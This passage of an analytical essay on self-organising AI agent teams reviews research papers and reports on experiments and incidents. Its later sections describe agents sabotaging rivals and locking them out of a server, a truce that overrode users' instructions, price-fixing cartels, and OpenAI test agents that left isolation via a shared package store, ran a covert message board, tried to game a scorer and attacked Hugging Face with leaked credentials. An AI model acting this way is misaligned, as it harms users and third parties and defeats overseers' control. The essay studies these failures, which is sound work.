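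Sequential also differs from Coordinator in two ways, because its agents choose their own roles and can read finished work before they start. Dochkina attributes Sequential's advantage mainly to the finished work, which is more reliable than a plan or an intention. If so, a team with assigned roles might do just as well if its agents worked in the same order and read the same material, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

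The paper reports a more direct test of role choice, with eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and also 0.574 with fixed roles. On the four-point scale, Claude did less than a tenth of a grade better with free choice, and GLM-5 did about a fifth of a grade worse. The paper gives no significance test for either difference.

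Dochkina concludes that self-organisation suits only models above some threshold of ability, because an agent must be able to judge what it is good at. Two models are too few to establish a threshold. GLM-5 is also a questionable example of a model below the threshold, because the paper counts it among the strong models that gained about 12% by moving from Coordinator to Sequential. Tastan and colleagues found that reorganising the links between agents helped even a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A threshold for choosing roles may still exist, but it wouldn't apply to every kind of self-organisation.

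A second argument for the threshold is weaker. Claude scored 0.689 in structured teams of 32 with fixed roles and 0.875 in Sequential teams of 16, which Dochkina takes as a sign that rigid structures hold strong models back. But DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 to 0.829 between the same two tests. Because the tests differed in team size and other conditions, they provide little evidence about how role choice affects either model.

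The paper's claim about scale also needs a qualification. Average quality was nearly the same with 64 agents (0.964) as with 256 (0.967), but Dochkina measured this on the easiest tasks, where scores were already close to the maximum. The 256-agent teams cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45% of their agents contributed nothing.

It is also unclear how many runs the paper covers. The abstract gives 25,000, but the table of experiments lists 660, 8,020 and 12,130 tasks, which add up to 20,810. The rest might be runs of four other protocols, whose detailed results Dochkina saved for another paper. The discrepancy matters less than the lack of human grading. Dochkina warns that the judge model may score wordy answers higher, and a protocol in which each agent builds on everyone else's work could easily produce them. The paper lists a human check of 50 to 100 tasks as future work.

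### Agents that invent jobs, and agents that take none

Agents in the Sequential teams could decline to take part. In one experiment, 60 Sequential agents contributed nothing, 38 of them by choice. Under Coordinator, 60 agents also contributed nothing, all because the coordinator had excluded them. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%.

Abstaining can keep an agent from cluttering the result with unneeded work. Dochkina links abstaining to quality, but the only evidence is that Sequential scored higher than Coordinator, which could have other causes. Dochkina also states that weaker models abstain too much and leave parts of the task undone, but GLM-5's low abstention rate doesn't fit that claim. Still, abstaining is a danger for any check that rarely finds anything. If A5 has seen no fraud for a month, it may reasonably decide that it has nothing to add, and then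 no agent checks for fraud.

When the agents did take part, they kept inventing roles. Teams of eight produced 5,006 different role names during the experiments, and teams of 64 produced 5,010. In the larger teams, 54% of the names appeared only once. Sixteen Claude agents used 115 roles in ten tasks. Some of these names probably describe the same job. An "invoice reviewer" and a "billing checker", for example, may do identical work, so the number of distinct functions is likely to be much smaller.

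Self-chosen roles are a practical problem for auditors because companies often write their controls in terms of roles, such as a rule that an approver may not release payments. To test that rule, an auditor lists the approvers and examines a sample of their work. If each agent makes up a title for each batch of invoices, the auditor has no list of approvers, and a title that appears once has no history to compare with. The auditor would first have to work out which of thousands of titles involved approving anything.

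An alternative is to audit actions. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, recorded each step of a team's work together with the agent's role, the type of action, the evidence used and the result of any check. (This Liu is not the lead author of the DyLAN paper.) With such a record and a lasting identity for each agent, an auditor could find every case where one agent both approved and paid an invoice, whatever title it was using. The company could still let agents choose their titles, but its rules would have to refer to permissions and actions.

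### The cost of working out who does what

Even if agents can switch roles without overhead, a team must first work out who should do what. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, calculates the overhead of this step for two very simple teams.

In the first example, two programs each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1, and must report whether the bits differ. If they have kept their roles from earlier tasks, one program sends its bit and the other compares the two and reports, which takes 13 operations. Without roles, both send and both report, which takes 18. A single program holding both bits needs five. Agreeing on roles adds three operations to one task and saves five on each later task, but a team that didn't keep its roles between tasks would perform three extra operations every time and never get the saving.

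Finding roles is harder when the agents differ. Suppose there are $n$ workers and $n$ roles, each worker suits exactly one role, and the only way to learn which is to try. The first role may need $n-1$ trials, because the last remaining worker must fit if all the others fail. The next may need $n-2$, and so on. The total in the worst case is

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

or 28 trials for eight workers. Once the team has stored the answer, it can send each request straight to the right worker. If it replaces four workers at once and doesn't know which newcomer fits which job, it may need six more trials.

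These counts come from toy problems, so they don't predict the cost of a real team, but they help explain when one-off roles are reasonable. Eight copies of one model with the same tools can all do the same jobs, so the team has little to learn about who should do which job. But if only A8 can reach the bank, or if A5 runs on a model that is unusually good at spotting forged documents, a team that starts afresh with each task loses useful knowledge.

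### Which structure suits which work

A single agent may work best for a small task that one capable model can handle. Liu compared seven arrangements, including a single agent, a human-style hierarchy, a committee and a "blackboard", where agents read and write a shared record of the task and its evidence. An adaptive arrangement, in which a controller picks the structure to fit each task, came first, and the blackboard came second. The hierarchy and the committee did worse than the single agent. However, this ranking comes from a simulation, which scored 8,000 invented tasks under each arrangement.

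The simulation describes a task by seven properties, such as how easily it divides into parts and how risky it is. Liu's assumptions determine how each property affects the benefits and drawbacks of teamwork. For instance, when a task's parts are tightly connected, passing information between agents takes more effort. The results follow from those assumptions and can't confirm that real agents behave the same way.

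Liu also ran real models, but only 12 times per arrangement with commercial models and 8 times with open-source ones, and without testing the hierarchy or the committee. The main measure was

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{quality}\times\text{chance of success}}{1+\lambda\times\text{cost}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. With the commercial models, a single agent scored 92.0 for quality and 81.4 for efficiency. The blackboard had slightly better quality, at 94.1, but its efficiency fell to 45.1. The adaptive teams scored 92.6 and 53.6. With the open-source models, all three team arrangements had higher quality than the single agent, though they succeeded on five runs out of eight against the single agent's four. One extra success is too little to build on.

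Teams are more useful when the work divides into separate parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and structures, using the same tools and computing budget. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning that split easily into parts, but up to 70.0% worse on planning in which each step depended on the last. Teams without central verification also tended to spread errors more than centrally coordinated ones. A company could therefore let a team of agents divide up a thousand contracts to read, then have one agent plan the negotiations.

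Connected work may still need a team when no single agent has all the required abilities. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) describes wildfire simulations of this kind, in which agents controlled firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters on 25 missions. The largest mission had 50 agents under five group managers, who answered to one overall manager. The overall manager divided the mission into phases, such as finding the fire and then sending crews to it, and the group managers assigned tasks that could be done at the same time.

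Teams with hierarchies designed by a human expert succeeded in 53.1% of runs. Teams with hierarchies designed by a language model succeeded in 42.2% of runs when a second model criticised the design and 35.2% when none did. Four earlier systems succeeded in 6.9% to 13.5% of runs. One of them, CAMON, lets leadership emerge during the work and is the closest in the comparison to a self-organising team. The differences are large and each method was run 1,000 times, but the systems also differed in their prompts and planning methods, so the hierarchy may account for only part of the gap.

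Most of the human-designed teams weren't especially hierarchical either. The average depth was 1.20 levels, where 1 means a single manager over all the workers. When nobody criticised their designs, the language models built deeper structures and assigned tasks badly more often. The benefit seems to come from fitting the structure to the mission, and extra layers alone did not help. Ji and colleagues fixed each hierarchy before the mission began, so when a helicopter failed or a second fire broke out, managers could change assignments but not the chain of command. The researchers leave changes to the hierarchy for future work.

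On short questions with one right answer, a flat team that votes can do better than a team with a leader. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, compared teams of three to seven agents running on small models. In flat teams, the agents answered separately, revised their answers after reading the others', and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions and could overrule everyone else. They report that flat teams were 5.26 percentage points more accurate on average, but the accuracies they list for each model imply a gap of about eight points, so its exact size is uncertain. The difference was significant on only two of the four tests. People fixed both structures in advance, and the leader ran on the same model as its subordinates, so it had little reason to overrule them.

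Votes and open discussion work less well when one member knows more than the others. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of freely interacting agents performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents looked for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. This habit also gave them some protection against a member with harmful input. If a company can identify the expert in advance, it makes more sense to let that agent decide and have the others check the decision.

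Free interaction doesn't always have this effect. Pappu and colleagues' teams used strategies that had worked on earlier problems and beat their strongest member. Self-organisation may therefore be better for finding a structure than for running every task. It would also suit work whose parts nobody can list beforehand, as long as agents can see what their teammates have finished. The evidence for this last condition comes mostly from Dochkina's experiment, which needs to be repeated with real work and human graders.

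### Recovery after losing agents

A team that can change its own structure should cope better when a member fails. Dochkina tested this with 32 agents by removing one at random, removing a "hub" agent, or switching a quarter of the team to another model. Quality recovered within one iteration every time.

The test of losing a hub is less demanding than it sounds, because every agent in these teams was linked to every other, so removing the hub was much like removing any other agent. A team that depends on one coordinator could react very differently. The structured teams that scored highest for resilience, at 0.959, didn't choose their own roles. Their method assigned subtasks according to each agent's record of skills. In the pilot, where agents did choose, Sequential scored 0.829 for resilience, Coordinator scored 0.774, and Shared and Broadcast scored below 0.6.

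Spare routes for information seem to matter more than free choice of role. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) disrupted communication in three fixed structures. In the chain and the hierarchy, a worker's findings had only one route to the agents that needed them, so a lost message could ruin the task. The flat structure also sent the findings along a second route, and improved on the hierarchy by 17.5% to 29.4% across different mixes of tasks. This advantage nearly disappeared when the fault occurred before the two routes split. Silent failures, where nothing signals that the task has gone wrong, were almost as common in the flat structure (16.6% of runs) as in the chain (17.6%).

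Dochkina's Sequential protocol has some of this protection because each agent reads the work of all its predecessors and can often continue if one of them produced nothing. But because the order is fixed, an agent that is much slower than the rest delays everyone behind it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists such stragglers among the problems that agent teams share with networks of computers.

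An agent that keeps running but gives bad answers can be harder to deal with than one that stops, because its teammates go on using those answers. *ResMAS* (2026) simulated this by giving each agent a set chance of producing a random response in every round. In its example, a hierarchy withstood the errors better than a team with one central agent, and better prompts also made a substantial difference. Classifying teams only by whether they have a coordinator is therefore too crude, because a hierarchy with several managers can survive mistakes that would spread through a team with a single centre.

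*MeshHeal* (2026) describes a decentralised network that can repair itself when agents degrade. Its test team had six agents, with three able to do each of two kinds of work, so there was usually a substitute. Accuracy was 83.1% with healthy agents and 83.9% with degraded ones. Decentralisation alone was clearly not enough to achieve this, since AgentNet, another decentralised system, fell from 72.9% to 55.7%. AutoGen, a common framework for conversations between agents, fell from 78.7% to 42.4%. But MeshHeal's protection required more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It used about 51,000 per task in the degraded phase, compared with AutoGen's 15,000. The researchers were also testing their own method, and they used exam-style questions, where replacing a weak agent has no side effects.

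If A7 took over from a failed A8 in the invoice team, one agent could again both approve an invoice and pay it. A spare payment agent that can't approve anything would avoid this, but the company would be paying for an agent that is usually idle.

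## Anthropic's experiments with agents left to organise themselves

In the teams that did best in Dochkina's experiment, agents chose their own roles but worked in a set order. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes tests in which the agents were also left to decide the order of work. The agents were all instances of Claude, usually of the same model. In the largest test, up to 80 of them worked on one project.

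In some of the tests, the agents kept the same positions throughout instead of reorganising. Those tests help to separate the failures of self-organisation from failures that any group of identical models might have. The researchers invented the situations and published their results without a formal paper or code. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that the results show such failures can happen but can't be used to estimate how often they happen in practice.

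### The search for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each flaw was new and valid. For comparison, independent agents searched parts of the code that the researchers had picked for them. Some figures in the table come from a reader's summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, which took them from Anthropic's chart.

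| Model | Flaws found by the team | Flaws found by independent agents | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 266 | 21 | 12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 41 | 14 | 3 |

With Mythos Preview, the stronger model, the team found 12.7 times as many flaws as the independent agents. But it also processed 4.2 times as many tokens (27 million versus 6.5 million). The team could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to focus on each project's core code, where only about half of the team's finds were. Dividing 12.7 by 4.2 and then by 2 leaves a factor of about 1.5, and on this basis Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. The 1.5 is a rough figure, partly because the team used some of its tokens to search code outside the core.

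The team's agents built their own tools, specialised in particular types of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. So copies of one model can develop different roles when they have a forum and enough time. It's harder to tell how much organising themselves helped, because the independent agents lacked both the forum and the freedom to choose where to look. A third group with that freedom but no forum would have separated the two effects.

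Anthropic also describes the methods as largely complementary, since they had only 12 finds in common. But those 12 are more than half of the independent agents' 21 finds, and many of the team's other finds were in places where the independent agents weren't looking. Running both searches would still have found nine flaws that the team missed.

### Building a game

An agent that missed a flaw didn't hold up its teammates, but agents in larger software projects depend on one another's code. Anthropic therefore asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. A third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take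 assignments from it.

Anthropic reports that the choice of instructions made little difference. All three versions of the instructions produced bad games, which didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. This is only weak evidence that structure doesn't matter, because when every team fails, the test can't show which structure works best. Anthropic's charts also average the three versions together, which hides any difference between them.

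*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the chief executive had authority in name only, since it couldn't cancel work, manage a budget or take unclear questions to a person. The objection is fair, because Anthropic describes only an instruction to obey the chief executive, with nothing in the software to enforce it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a coordinator with real control over the work would perform.

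The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic first measured how much of the agents' work ended up in the game. An agent submits a change to the shared code as a pull request, and the change takes effect once someone merges it. In teams of 80, agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged very few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on the newer models merged most of their requests.

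A team can also avoid conflicts by never touching the same files. Anthropic therefore measured code sharing as well. If $p_{if}$ is the proportion of file $f$ that agent $i$ wrote, its definition amounts to

$$S_i=\frac{\sum_f p_{if}\,(1-p_{if})}{\sum_f p_{if}}.$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores $0.09/1.1$, or about 0.08. An agent that wrote half of each file scores 0.5. A few small edits to other agents' files therefore barely raise the score of an agent that mostly works alone.

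The median agent running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview had a low score, and Anthropic concludes that these agents hardly worked together. That may be too harsh, because human programmers often divide a project into files with separate owners to avoid interfering with each other's work. A low score could reflect either this kind of division or isolation. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and its games were also bad.

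The freedom to reorganise probably didn't cause the older models' conflicts, since giving them set roles and a chief executive made little difference. A fixed team of the same models would probably conflict too, unless its designer also gave each agent separate files.

### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game test, 30 agents started at the same moment, and eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was free to build anything impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which calculates realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents in that group with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they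 could talk to one another.

Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the information they have. Agents that share all three tend to make the same choices. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude.

Some of these coincidences appeared in the agents' first actions, and changes in structure didn't cause them. A designer can hide the tendency by giving each agent a different task, but it returns when several agents face the same problem. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes such a case. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The agents had no coordinator. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file, so that no two would take the same one.

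This worked while there were many separate tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was a single task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini kept the team the same but changed the test so that an established compiler handled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. The agents then hit different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

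Identical choices are most dangerous when a company relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes. Suppose A6 and A7 both check every invoice, and each misses one forgery in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss one in a hundred. If $p$ is the chance that each agent misses a forgery and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss it is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

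*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. At that correlation, about seven forgeries in a hundred would get past both A6 and A7. The second check would catch only 29% of the forgeries the first missed, instead of the 90% it would catch if their errors were independent. Errors on invoices may be more or less correlated than errors in forecasting, but two approvals from copies of one model give less protection than they appear to.

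Adding more copies helps little. With average correlation $\rho$, $N$ agents are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so ten copies are worth about 1.4. In the forecasting experiment, a market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. Between different models the correlation was 0.396, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

Mixing models therefore helps, but less than a company might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers also pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. The number of suppliers is thus a poor measure of independence.

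Better models may not solve the problem either. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model judged a teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three copies were wrong at the same time 1.66 times as often as would be expected from the model's accuracy and how hard the teammate was to judge. Two smaller models did not show this excess.

Giving agents fixed roles doesn't remove shared errors. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) assigned the roles of advocate, domain expert and skeptic to agents built on the same model, and had them debate whether evidence supported a claim. Across six datasets, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.671 to 0.927. The skeptic was more independent on some datasets, where its errors had a correlation with the advocate's as low as 0.288. But a majority vote came before the skeptic's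 veto, so the other two agents could decide the answer. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found correlated errors and converging preferences in teams with a central coordinator, and none of the remedies it tried worked.

### A flooded queue and a price agreement

Agents that make the same choice can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

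An agent might gain by sending requests more often, but not when every agent does so. Changing roles did not cause this problem. A fixed team would flood the queue too if each agent had its own jobs to submit and no limit on its requests. A scheduler or a cap on requests would prevent it in either kind of team. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on common rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

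In the pricing experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of this situation, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

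When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but the evidence is weaker because competition between sellers with equal costs also produces equal prices. How far the prices stayed above 10 matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

Agents also explicitly fixed prices in tests by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates agents in simulated businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The samples are small, and Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted more with the other agents.

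Anthropic's sellers colluded even though their positions stayed the same throughout, so agents can collude without self-organising. People who run a market can close private channels, which at least prevents explicit deals. Closing them is harder if the agents can create new links among themselves.

### Groups that overlook the member who knows

Another experiment used the "hidden profile", a task from social psychology. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents pointed decisively to the right one. For the group to succeed, an agent had to recognise that its own information mattered, and the others had to believe it.

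Anthropic ran this test 400 times with each model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so for most models the discussion failed to overcome the misleading shared facts. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could solve the problem. The groups failed because the agents either didn't share the decisive facts or didn't convince each other with them.

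These groups never changed their structure, and a fixed team would fail in the same way. Anthropic points out that groups of people do too. Self-organisation could make the problem worse if the team gave more influence to agents whose answers match the others', as SelfOrg does. For a decision this small, it would be safer to collect every agent's facts and give them all to one agent before any agent states a preference.

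Believing a lone source more readily won't always help, because that source may be lying. In a companion test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The agent could identify the liar only by noticing contradictions between the reports. In the routing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

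The two tests measure opposite mistakes, so making agents generally more trusting or more suspicious would improve one result and worsen the other. People rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to trust in a particular case, but Anthropic argues that agents have no equivalent yet. A reputation would also be harder to build in a team whose agents keep changing roles, because a good record at matching invoices is weak evidence that an agent can judge fraud well.

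### Three agents with incompatible orders

The most serious failure came from an experiment in which three copies of one model received contradictory tasks. All three had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The copies didn't know about each other at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and watched each run for four hours.

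With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. It ended in a settlement by force when one agent shut the others out of the system, in passivity when all but one gave up, and in a truce when all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs were still unsettled when time ran out.

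Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*. Anthropic counts a run as a truce even if one agent first shut out the others, then reversed this and made peace, as happened in some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

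Although stronger models sometimes behave better, Anthropic found that they can also resort to force faster. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In early internal use, it sometimes interpreted its permissions too liberally. A rival agent may therefore bring out a tendency the model already has.

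It's also unclear why the newer models make peace more often. A short LessWrong post named after the study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, guesses that Anthropic trained them to cooperate, but offers no evidence. If Anthropic did, the result may not carry over to other developers' models.

The conflict began with the contradictory orders, not with a change of structure. A fixed team would have the same problem if one manager told A7 to pay suppliers early for a discount and another told A8 to hold back all payments until the end of the quarter. But these agents could also fight by reconfiguring the team, shutting their rivals out of the server, and they could do this only because the researchers had given them administrator access. If only people had been able to change access, the agents could still have obstructed one another, but none could have won by locking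 the others out.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in which they agreed to compare the program's speed in each language and keep the fastest version. The Rust agent proposed a contest that it expected Rust to win and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing a favourable measure. The other two agents then handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

The program could end up in only one language, so two of the three users were bound to lose what they had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce* objects to that loss, but the stronger objection is that the agents decided which users would lose, and one agent had shaped the rule in its own favour. This failure does come from self-organisation, because the agents invented their own way of settling the dispute and let it override their users' instructions. With a fixed chain of command, whoever was responsible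 for the program would have chosen the language.

In many of the successful truces, the agents asked a human to intervene. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs and explained that their instructions conflicted. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs included such a request, and the requests it describes came after the sabotage. The agents could have asked as soon as they found that someone else was rewriting the same program, before any of them had done damage.

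## The OpenAI agents that formed a hierarchy and attacked Hugging Face

Anthropic's researchers deliberately put their agents together, but OpenAI intended the agents in its July 2026 security tests to work alone, without access to one another or the internet. About 1,200 of them made contact with each other anyway. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

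The most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, covers a longer period and includes more about how the models were trained.

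### A team that was meant to have no links

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough for several days of work. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, which is a fixed structure where the set of links $E$ in $C=(A,r,E)$ is empty.

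But the agents had to install software, and all used the same internal package store. The store didn't keep its users apart, so agents noticed traces of one another's downloads. The basic permission needed to install a package also let them leave notes that others could read. These permissions allowed any two agents to communicate, even though the designers' interaction graph had no lines between them. A company would make the same mistake if it stopped A7 and A8 from messaging each other but let both edit the same spreadsheet.

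OpenAI's agents had used the store this way before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to upload it, and the next day other agents began to find such notes. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

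On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents built a new board within a day. They still tended to build boards because the research model behind most of them had been in training while the earlier boards existed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand in early July what the messages between agents meant.

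### From a request for help to joint projects

Most agents that looked for a way around the rules had a task they couldn't do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22% of the set, that no model has solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

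Late on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. It doesn't seem to have planned an organisation, and it later mistook the other agents' messages for a discovery they had made on their own. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, many of them questions. Agents with the same task then formed small teams, and agents with different tasks began looking for a trick that would work for everyone.

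The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers that the test expected. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers. Most of what the group did next, including the attack, was an attempt to pass this nonexistent check. The group had hundreds of members but didn't correct the mistake, perhaps because about 95% of the attackers ran on the same model.

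### A coordinator that nobody appointed

On the morning of 9 July, another agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. It had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. Wijk and colleagues call this agent PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] noticed that agents were duplicating one another's work and reasoned that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

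While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Its reach was wider than these figures suggest, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The 10% figure is also uncertain, because it compares counts from two methods of classifying messages.

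Even so, other agents sent about nine in ten assignments, so the group is better described as several overlapping chains of delegation than as one pyramid. PHASEONE[big] also didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face.

PHASEONE[big]'s authority seems to have come from having more time than most agents and from inheriting good notes. No agent elected it, no contribution score promoted it, and it couldn't force anyone to obey. But unlike the equally powerless chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment, it was offering work on a problem that hundreds of agents already wanted to solve.

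A layer of recruiters formed below PHASEONE[big]. Some experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out, so PHASEONE[big] told long-running agents to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the first agent's task was lost anyway and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent reasoned that it "should obey collective" and appears to have given in, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

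The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, veto a plan or call for a stop. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, then announced a countdown to give others time to veto its plan. After the countdown, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked the teammate.

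The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, which made the veto meaningless. Another found that someone had overwritten its work even though it had asked them to hold. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that this agent had any right to give orders.

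Useful habits spread when agents copied them. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox received nothing. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea. Others then copied it, and one of their mailboxes collected 124 entries.

Excluding files, about 5% of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify were orders, such as assignments, holds and vetoes. More than half shared information or ideas.

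Sociologists who study disasters call a group emergent when both its task and its structure are new, as when neighbours who have never worked together organise a search after an earthquake. The OpenAI agents fit this description well. They had not worked together before but shared a problem, took direction from whichever agent had time and information, and made up rules when they got in each other's way. However, most of them were copies of one model, whereas neighbours bring different knowledge to a search. Officials can also usually see what neighbours are doing, but nobody at OpenAI was watching the agents' new board.

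### Hundreds of agents change target in a day

PHASEONE10841 had suggested on 9 July that a restricted dataset on Hugging Face might be useful, and asked on the board for credentials. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials on the public internet and posted them, but this remained a side project for the rest of the day.

Early on 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to disclose data it should have protected. A second agent repeated the result and posted it for everyone. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack, which they called lanes, and new coordinators appeared. One of the most important was JAN183411, the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

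Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
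| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
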